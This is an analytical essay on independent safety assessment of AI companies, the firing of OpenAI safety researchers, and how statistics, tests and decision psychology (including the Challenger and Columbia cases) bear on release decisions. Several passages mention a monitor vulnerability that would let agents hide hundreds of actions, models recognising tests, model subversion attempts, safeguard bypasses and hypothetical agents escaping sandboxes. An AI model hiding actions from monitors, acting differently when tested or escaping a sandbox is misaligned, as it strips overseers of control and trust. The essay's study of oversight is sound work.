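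Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's factual points largely match the assessors' own accounts.

OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees and that the company expects these relationships to deepen. There is some evidence for that expectation, since OpenAI and Transluce both intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions. If that happens, an outsider could examine part of how OpenAI forms judgements from evidence.

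### The dismissed researchers

Assessors also need employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leaders. Its recipients included the board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The researchers feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor the reasoning of advanced models, and protect open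 discussion with other safety researchers.

Korbak said a manager told him he had been fired because of how he communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the researchers' claim that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives.

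OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes and was committed to embedding outside assessors.

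OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The Safety and Security Committee is in a better position to judge, because it can demand reports from the company and the letter was addressed to it. An internal auditor could have looked into the case too, if OpenAI had one who reported to the board.

Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may conclude that contact with assessors is dangerous. Under Apollo's agreement, when an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who had just seen three colleagues lose their jobs might decide not to write at all. For much the same reason, aviation has special protections for people who report safety problems.

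California's law protects covered employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority over the problem, but it does not list outside assessors such as METR among the recipients. A written rule on what staff may tell assessors would protect both employees and the company's secrets, and make a dispute like this one much easier to settle.

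### Whether outsiders can judge well

One objection to outside assessors is that they know less than the company does. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

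Outsiders can still find faults that the company has missed. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public was given a broad summary.

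Two people achieved this in three weeks because finding a fault is much easier than confirming that there are none. One way past a monitor is enough to show that it is defective, however little else the assessors have seen. Apollo has a harder task with one of the claims it is examining, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose there had been three attempts, scattered at random through the company's records, and Apollo could see only a fifth of the records. The chance that it would miss all three is

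0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. A clean result under those limits would give a committee very little information. Until access improves, committees should give far more weight to outsiders' bad news than to their reassurance.

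Companies have some good reasons to limit access. CNA reports that companies worry assessors could take trade secrets to rivals, and each extra person with access to a powerful model gives thieves another possible way to steal it. The agreements already address part of this risk by requiring assessors to work on site. When a company still needs to withhold information from the public, it could often show it to independent directors, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Transluce's full report.

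The assessors may also lack independence. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded assessor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accounting has a precedent for such a rule. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, the energy company paid large consulting fees to its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to public companies they audit.

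Non-profit assessors have fewer commercial ties, but they still face pressure. A company can decline to renew an agreement with an assessor it finds difficult, and without access the assessor has little to publish. The field is also small, and many people qualified to do this work have worked for or alongside the companies they would assess.

Independent assessors may have the opposite bias and recommend too much caution, because an organisation whose purpose is to find dangers loses little if a useful model arrives six months late. This is a good reason not to give assessors a veto, but it does not weaken the case for letting them collect evidence and report it. Directors and regulators can weigh their findings against the drawbacks of delay.

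## What a record without disasters can prove

Suppose an outside assessor with full access to a company's records confirmed that none of its releases had ever caused severe harm. People who favour judging by tests and experience would count this as evidence that the company's methods work, while people who want proof of safety in advance would say it shows very little. A standard statistical method can settle part of the disagreement by working out how high a risk could be when the harm has never happened.

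### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem with rare complications. If none of n patients suffers a complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death.

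To derive the rule for AI releases, let p be the probability that a release causes severe harm. If releases are independent and p is the same each time, the probability that n releases all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For a company with 40 releases and no severe harm, the bound is about 7% per release. With 300 releases, it is about 1%.

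Eypasch's group applied the rule to published reports on keyhole surgery to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned a patient who died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The bound is the highest plausible risk, and the actual risk may be much lower. But a clean record is quite likely even when the risk is unacceptably high. If one release in 50 led to a disaster, a company would still have a 45% chance of getting through 40 releases without one.

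*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations, and recommends a candid estimate based on all the available information. A committee that used 7% in the earlier calculation of the cost of delay would find almost any delay worthwhile, even if everything else it knew pointed to a far lower risk.

Counting in smaller units doesn't make a company's record better evidence of safety. Suppose people held a billion conversations with those 40 models. The bound per conversation is then only 3 in a billion, but that rate would still produce three disasters on average over the next billion conversations, just as a rate of 3/40 would over the next 40 releases.

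### Littlewood and Strigini's result

Aircraft makers have to meet a much stricter standard than 1%. Critical systems on airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a computer system met such a standard before it went into service.

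They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Before anyone could give a system an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, they would have to watch it run without failure for that long, which is about 114,000 years.

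By the same formula, a company that has gone three years without a disaster would have a 75% chance of avoiding one for the next year and a 50% chance of avoiding one for the next three. A real committee knows more than the length of its record, so these aren't serious forecasts, but they show that most of its confidence has to come from something other than that record.

Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who has time for 1,000 hours of testing and wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini also found that a developer's good record with earlier products helps, but that adding it to a long test without failures does not dramatically increase confidence.

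The result is awkward for the first two views. Experience cannot show that the risk of a catastrophe is extremely low, and a safety case written in advance cannot easily show it either, since it draws on the same kinds of evidence. Supporters of requiring proof in advance can keep their rule, but they would have to accept that some systems might never meet it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument and thought its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but these tests left doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that marked the results could be trusted. They also objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They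 wrote that when a standard can't be reached, society can accept a less strict one, but should openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk.

### Why some releases don't count

The rule of three assumes that every trial carries the same risk, that the trials are independent and that somebody would notice a failure. AI releases fit these assumptions badly.

Each new model is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar case, in which a development method has produced n successful products in a row. An observer who started with no knowledge of the method would estimate the next product's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 40 successes, that is 41/42, so the risk of failure is about 2.4%. This is lower than the 7% upper bound because it is a best guess. The estimate assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed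 out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

With AI models, there is a specific reason to doubt that the future will resemble the past. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release because of the models' own limitations. In its tests, even the most advanced models had been too weak to pose severe risks in fields such as biology, whether or not they had safeguards. The clean record up to that point is therefore almost no evidence of how well safeguards would hold back a stronger model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists from universities, companies and governments helped to write, notes that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

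People also use the models differently over time. A model that only answered questions last year may now have a successor that runs programs and controls a browser. More users also mean more total running time, which makes rare faults more likely to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation. A company that ran 10,000 copies of a model around the clock would reach 5,000 years of operation in six months.

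Some harm takes time to appear or to be recognised. According to the Singapore document, posts about emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose sharply on a Reddit forum nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. A criminal using a model's help to build a biological weapon might need longer than that to finish, and the model's release would look harmless in the meantime.

The invented figures in this table show how quickly a record of 40 clean releases can shrink. They use the exact formula because 3/n is too high when n is small.

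| Releases that count as trials | Number | Upper bound on the risk per release |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40 | 7% |
| Those at least a year old | 25 | 11% |
| Those capable of severe harm | 10 | 26% |
| Those capable of severe harm and at least a year old | 4 | 53% |

If the company would have traced only half of any severe harms to its models, the 7% in the first row would become about 14%. The bottom row is the most relevant to a committee judging a powerful new model, and it is compatible with almost any opinion about the risk.

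### How far a good test result should reassure a committee

A company can test a model instead of waiting to see what happens. OpenAI's procedure allows scores below the indicative thresholds to settle whether a model is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the company should be less confident that a low-scoring model is safe if the test often misses dangerous models or if the danger seemed likely beforehand.

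In the following invented example, a committee thinks before testing that there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of models without the capability. The result is reassuring. The chance that the model is dangerous anyway is

(0.30 × miss rate) / (0.30 × miss rate + 0.70 × 0.95).

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 such models, of which 300 have the capability and 700 do not.

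| | Test misses 5% of capable models | Test misses 40% of capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that pass as safe | 15 | 120 |
| Other models that pass as safe | 665 | 665 |
| Chance that a model which passed is capable | 15/680 ≈ 2% | 120/785 ≈ 15% |

Both committees would read in the report that the model stayed below the threshold. In one case the risk has fallen from 30% to 2%, and the committee could reasonably move on. In the other it has only halved, to 15%, which is far too high if the capability could lead to thousands of deaths.

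The starting estimate affects the conclusion as much as the test does. With the weaker test, a committee that began at 5% would end at about 2%, while one that began at 60% would end at about 39%. Two honest committees could therefore see the same result and still disagree widely about the risk, and they would do better to discuss their starting estimates than to argue over the score.

The miss rate is the hardest of these numbers to find. To measure it directly, staff would need models they already knew to be dangerous, and for an emerging risk there may be none. They could instead look back at earlier tests and count how often users or outside specialists later found an ability the tests had missed. This would give a rough figure that leaves out abilities nobody has found yet. A safety report that gives a reassuring score but no estimate of the miss rate omits the number the committee most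 needs.

### Why a test shows only the least a model can do

A success in a capability test proves more than a failure. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whatever the results of later tests. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. Larch's first score of 52 and the 58 it reached with better tools were therefore both lower bounds on its ability.

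The same reasoning applies to how a model behaves. The Singapore document describes the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on how badly the model could behave, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so readily that it affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

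Models that recognise tests add to the doubt. According to the Singapore document, Apollo Research saw so many signs of this in Claude 4.6 that it decided its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

Testers can reduce the gap between a model's score and its real ability. Besides the usual elicitation, they can make small changes to the model's internal workings to see whether hidden abilities appear. These methods raise the lower bound on the model's ability without setting an upper bound. To set an upper limit on the risk, a committee has to add an assumption, for example that no attacker will get much more out of the model than its best testers did. Experts may have good reasons to believe this, and the committee should ask for them.

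### Narrowing the range

Supporters of judging by tests can reply that nobody has to rely on one test or one clean record. Different kinds of tests, repeated trials and evidence from similar systems can all narrow the range of plausible risks.

#### Different kinds of tests

A second test helps most when it can catch what the first one missed. Suppose a committee uses two tests, each of which misses 40% of capable models and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16% of capable models, and passing both will lower the chance that a model is capable from 30% to about 7%. Passing a third such test would lower it to about 3%. More tests also produce more false alarms, and about 14% of harmless models would fail at least one of the three, compared with 5% for a single test.

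The gain is much smaller if both tests tend to miss the same capable models. If the second test missed 80% of the capable models that had got past the first, two reassuring results would leave a danger of about 13%, compared with 15% after one.

To make a system more reliable, software engineers sometimes have separate teams write different versions of the same program, hoping that the versions will not fail together. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that this helps, but much less than it would if the failures were independent. Different teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for every version. Similarly, two question-and-answer tests on biology would probably share many blind spots, while a written test and a laboratory trial should share fewer. This is a good reason for OpenAI's deep dives to use several kinds of evidence.

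#### Repeated trials

Repeated testing helps detect rare failures, but it can still miss them. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 300 failures in 100,000 such requests after release.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast rare harmful answers from a small set of requests. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. The researchers estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, then look at the highest probabilities, which rise predictably as the set grows. They can use the rise between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 100,000.

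A committee could use such a forecast to judge whether a safeguard that looked perfect in testing would hold after release. The researchers acknowledge that the forecasts depend on the requests in the test set and apply only to more requests of the same kind. If an attacker invented a new kind of request, the company would have no trend on which to base a forecast.

#### Evidence from similar systems

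The remaining question is how much the record of an old system should count toward a new one. Engineers who work on self-driving cars have studied this closely, because a car's software and surroundings keep changing. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that people often count either all of the old evidence or none of it, and presents a method that counts part of it.

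In their example, a car has driven safely through the winter, and the assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving situations in summer, when difficult conditions are less common. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident at the start that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations. To be cautious, the method uses the least favourable starting beliefs that fit these two levels of confidence.

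After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84% confident of the claim. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises this to about 90%, roughly the same gain as 120 more summer situations would give. Further winter driving adds less and less.

The exchange rate of roughly eight to one applies to the same car on the same roads in better weather. A new AI model differs far more from its predecessor. The method also relies on a belief that the new conditions are no worse, and a committee judging a more powerful model usually has reason to believe the opposite. The committee might accept that belief for a safeguard that staff have kept and improved, such as a filter on users' requests, but it could not accept it for the model's ability to help with an attack, because it is worried that this ability has increased.

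A related method fits the first view's preference for releasing models in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues that bases the pace of a self-driving car's release on a cautious forecast of how long it will run without failing. The first stage is small, and safe operation during it improves the forecast enough to justify a larger second stage. An AI company could widen access to a model in the same way, provided that a failure in the first stage would do only limited harm.

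Where it would not, the committee needs strong reasons for confidence before release. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests getting part of that confidence from separate safety systems that can prevent an accident when the main system fails and are simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. British guidance for nuclear power took a similar approach when Littlewood and Strigini wrote their first paper. Plant designers had to assume that a piece of safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good the evidence for it, and provide other protection.

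An AI company could likewise put a physical limit on a model's network connection and claim only a modest reduction in risk from its monitoring software, even if the software has no recorded failures. Engineers could then estimate how often each safeguard fails and combine the estimates, for example in an event tree, which follows an accident step by step. As in the Larch safety case, they would still have to check whether a capable model could defeat both safeguards at once.

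## How past outcomes distort the judgement of experienced people

A committee that understands these statistics can still misread its own record, because people who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision separately from its outcome. Psychologists have studied this mostly in students and sometimes in NASA staff. There appear to be no published experiments on directors or safety committees at AI developers, so everything below about them is inferred from other settings.

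### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds no new information about the decision. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested for it. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

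Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not, but they still showed the bias. So did all four students who said they had ignored the outcome.

The effect can be small. In the fourth experiment, 29 students also predicted each doctor's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that someone else had carried out the operation, and a good result raised their predictions by only about three points.

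The last experiment used a different design, in which each of 111 students saw only one outcome. They imagined that a fellow student had chosen twice between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. For 58 participants, the fellow student first picked a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. When the fellow student had won both times, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let that person choose again, and one became less willing. When the fellow student had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The fellow student who lost had made the better decision, because a losing card from the unknown deck was a good reason to switch, whereas a winning card was a reason to stay. The other 53 participants, who read that the ordinary deck came first, also showed the bias.

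Results can be useful evidence when someone judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Directors often don't, so they may reasonably ask more questions after a bad result. Baron and Hershey gave students all the relevant information, so the students didn't have this reason to consider the result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 692 online participants, without asking each person to rate both versions, and found the bias again.

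Outcome bias can also make cautious decisions look worse. In the third experiment, 40 students rated other people's choices between gambles. They thought less of someone who had turned down a gamble when told the gamble would have won. This effect was about half as large as that of the results people actually got. A safety committee that delays a model may therefore look timid if a competitor releases a similar one without trouble, even if the evidence justified the delay.

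### Learning about rare events from experience

Experience can also mislead people about how likely a harm is. A parent may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor who has given the vaccine for years may never have seen one. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared these two ways of learning about a risk.

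Researchers gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, choices between two options with different payoffs. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were consistent with people giving rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience, and five were statistically significant.

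The students had stopped looking too soon. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or seven times each. The chance of missing a 10% event in seven attempts is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

All 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent results also mattered more than earlier ones. Results from the second half of a student's button presses predicted 75% of final choices, while those from the first half predicted 59%.

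*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection from Fox and Hadar, who suggested that students who appeared to underweight rare events had judged their samples sensibly but had seen too few of those events. A later review of more than 70,000 choices (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on stated odds, but that some of the gap remained even when samples were not small. Telling a committee how high the risk could still be, for example by using the rule of three, should therefore reduce the error but may not eliminate it.

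The experiments involved small sums, and "rare" meant a probability of up to 20%. The harms that worry AI developers are probably far rarer, so a committee is even less likely to have seen one.

### When a near miss reassures people

People experience some failures that cause no harm because of luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA managers and contractors to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be facing the sun at an angle that let it keep working. In a third, the mission failed. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and as more deserving of promotion than the one whose mission failed, although all three had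 made the same decisions.

A second experiment tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups data on failures, but only one group also received a paragraph about near misses. In general, people who had the near-miss information thought the situation was less risky and were more likely to choose a dangerous option.

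If companies promote people based on outcomes, luck will affect who makes later decisions. Suppose ten executives each approve a release with a 10% chance of serious harm. On average, nine of the releases will cause no serious harm, and directors may think the executives who approved them are good judges of risk.

Near misses sometimes make people more cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one.

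A small change in the wording of an incident report could change how a committee reacts. "The agent left its sandbox but read no customer data" sounds reassuring, while "The agent could have read every customer's data for six hours" describes the same event but draws attention to the harm that luck prevented.

The evidence on near misses is narrower than the evidence on outcome bias, because Dillon and Tinsley worked on both the 2008 and 2012 studies and mostly asked participants to respond to imagined situations. People may behave differently in real ones. Dillon describes Dow and Cutter's study of evacuation in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. The study found no sign that the first storm had made people ignore the next warning.

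### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in, and cold made the rubber slower to seal the gap.

The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it burned about 0.05 inches into a ring 0.28 inches thick. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal. When the damage became common in 1984, managers accepted it because it had stayed within that limit and the second ring provided a backup. But NASA had already decided in 1982 that it could not rely on the backup in all conditions.

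After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the first ring in another booster joint and damaged the second. NASA responded with a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

#### The evening before the launch

The launch was forecast to be far colder than any earlier flight. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch with the joints below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. That flight had shown especially heavy signs of gas passing the first ring. But gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, and NASA's managers argued that the evidence did not establish a link between temperature and the leaks.

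Thiokol asked for a private discussion. A senior manager told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. His boss, Joe Kilminster, signed it instead. According to Vice, which quotes the official investigation, NASA told McDonald that it would pass on his concerns "in advisory capacity".

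The officials who gave final permission for the launch never heard that the engineers had recommended against it. Like those engineers, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot delay a release, but it records its reasoning in writing, which should make a disagreement more likely to reach the chief executive.

#### The missing flights

When NASA and Thiokol discussed temperature, they compared only the flights with damaged rings. Those seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, showed no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. The table covers the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered and counts damage in the type of joint that failed on *Challenger*.

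| Temperature of the joints | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F (12–17°C) | 4 | 0 |
| 66–75°F (19–24°C) | 3 | 11 |
| 76–81°F (24–27°C) | 0 | 5 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence because it picks out the four coldest flights after seeing the results, but it should have been enough to make someone ask for more tests.

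The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley carried out a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a method of estimating how the probability of an event changes with a condition such as temperature. One version of their model gave the probability p of damage to each ring at temperature t, in degrees Fahrenheit, as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

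"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" estimates that at 31°F, the temperature it uses for the Challenger launch, each primary O-ring in the booster's field joints had about an 82% chance of being damaged. At that rate, about five of the six rings would be damaged. Most damaged rings had still sealed, so the paper also estimates how often damage would lead to a complete failure. It puts the risk of a catastrophe at 13% or more, and calculates that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced the risk to around 2%.

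The 13% estimate is uncertain because the launch, at 31°F, was 22 degrees colder than any before it. If the true risk was close to 13%, *Challenger* would probably have survived, and NASA managers could have wrongly cited the flight as proof that the joints worked in freezing weather.

#### Engineers' and managers' estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

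The shuttle's record could hardly settle the disagreement. If the engineers' figure was right, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79,

and if the managers' was right, the chance was almost 1. The clean record favoured the managers by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1, though their estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower.

Feynman also criticised how managers justified accepting the damage. Gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that the erosion was "a clue that something was wrong." He compared the joint to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Even if the bridge stays up, the crack shows that its designers misunderstood something, because they did not intend the beam to crack at all.

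### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision to launch without relying on reckless managers. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal. NASA engineers noticed damage, formally recorded it as a risk, studied it and found a reason to accept it. The shuttle then flew safely, which seemed to confirm their reasoning. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

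According to Vaughan, most of those involved followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have solved the problem, and neither would requiring a formal review, since NASA had already held many. The commission put more weight on poor communication and pressure to keep to the launch schedule. The two explanations are compatible, because people under pressure are more drawn to convenient reasons for accepting damage.

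NASA repeated the pattern with *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had knocked a hole in the left wing during launch. The original design did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had done so regularly. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports foam strikes on at least seven earlier launches. In a summary for *Management Insights* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley write that NASA's engineers and managers appeared to lower their estimate of the danger after each successful mission.

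The official investigators of the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* concluded in 2003 that managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. During the shuttle's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers did not obtain them. The investigators found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. NASA already had the burden of proof that supporters of the second view want, but reversed it in practice once the danger had become familiar.

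Vaughan helped the investigators with their report, so their conclusion is not fully independent support for her theory. Her theory is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because engineers accept unexpected faults all the time and most of these faults never cause an accident. Someone who studies only the disasters leaves out the harmless faults, which is the same mistake people made when they looked only at the damaged rings.

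### What a safety committee could get wrong

#### A record with no incidents

Safety committee members who have approved a dozen releases without seeing serious harm may give that experience more weight than a written risk estimate of 1 in 50, much as the students gave the sampled losses too little weight. Outcome bias could make the error worse by convincing them that their earlier decisions were sound. They would do better to ask how likely the same record would have been if the danger were real, as in the 79% calculation for the shuttle.

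#### A record of harmless incidents

Suppose AI agents escape from a company's sandbox three times in a year and do no damage. A committee might conclude that escapes are harmless and stop treating them as urgent. But even if one escape in ten caused serious harm, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three did. At three escapes a year, the company could expect a serious incident about once every three years.

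It also matters why the escapes caused no harm. If a monitor caught each agent within a minute, the incidents are some evidence that the monitor works. If the agents found nothing worth attacking, the company was lucky. A committee that does not separate these cases may raise the number of escapes it tolerates each year, as NASA did with damaged O-rings. If the committee recorded a limit and the reasons for it before the first escape, later members could compare each year's total with that limit as well as with the previous year's total.

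#### A record with one vivid incident

A single dramatic event can draw attention away from other dangers. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks because people drove instead of flying. Other researchers have questioned how much of the increase came from extra driving, but the mechanism is plausible. After a break-in such as the one at Hugging Face, a committee could spend months on sandboxes and postpone a laboratory trial on biological weapons, even if the biological risk had not fallen.

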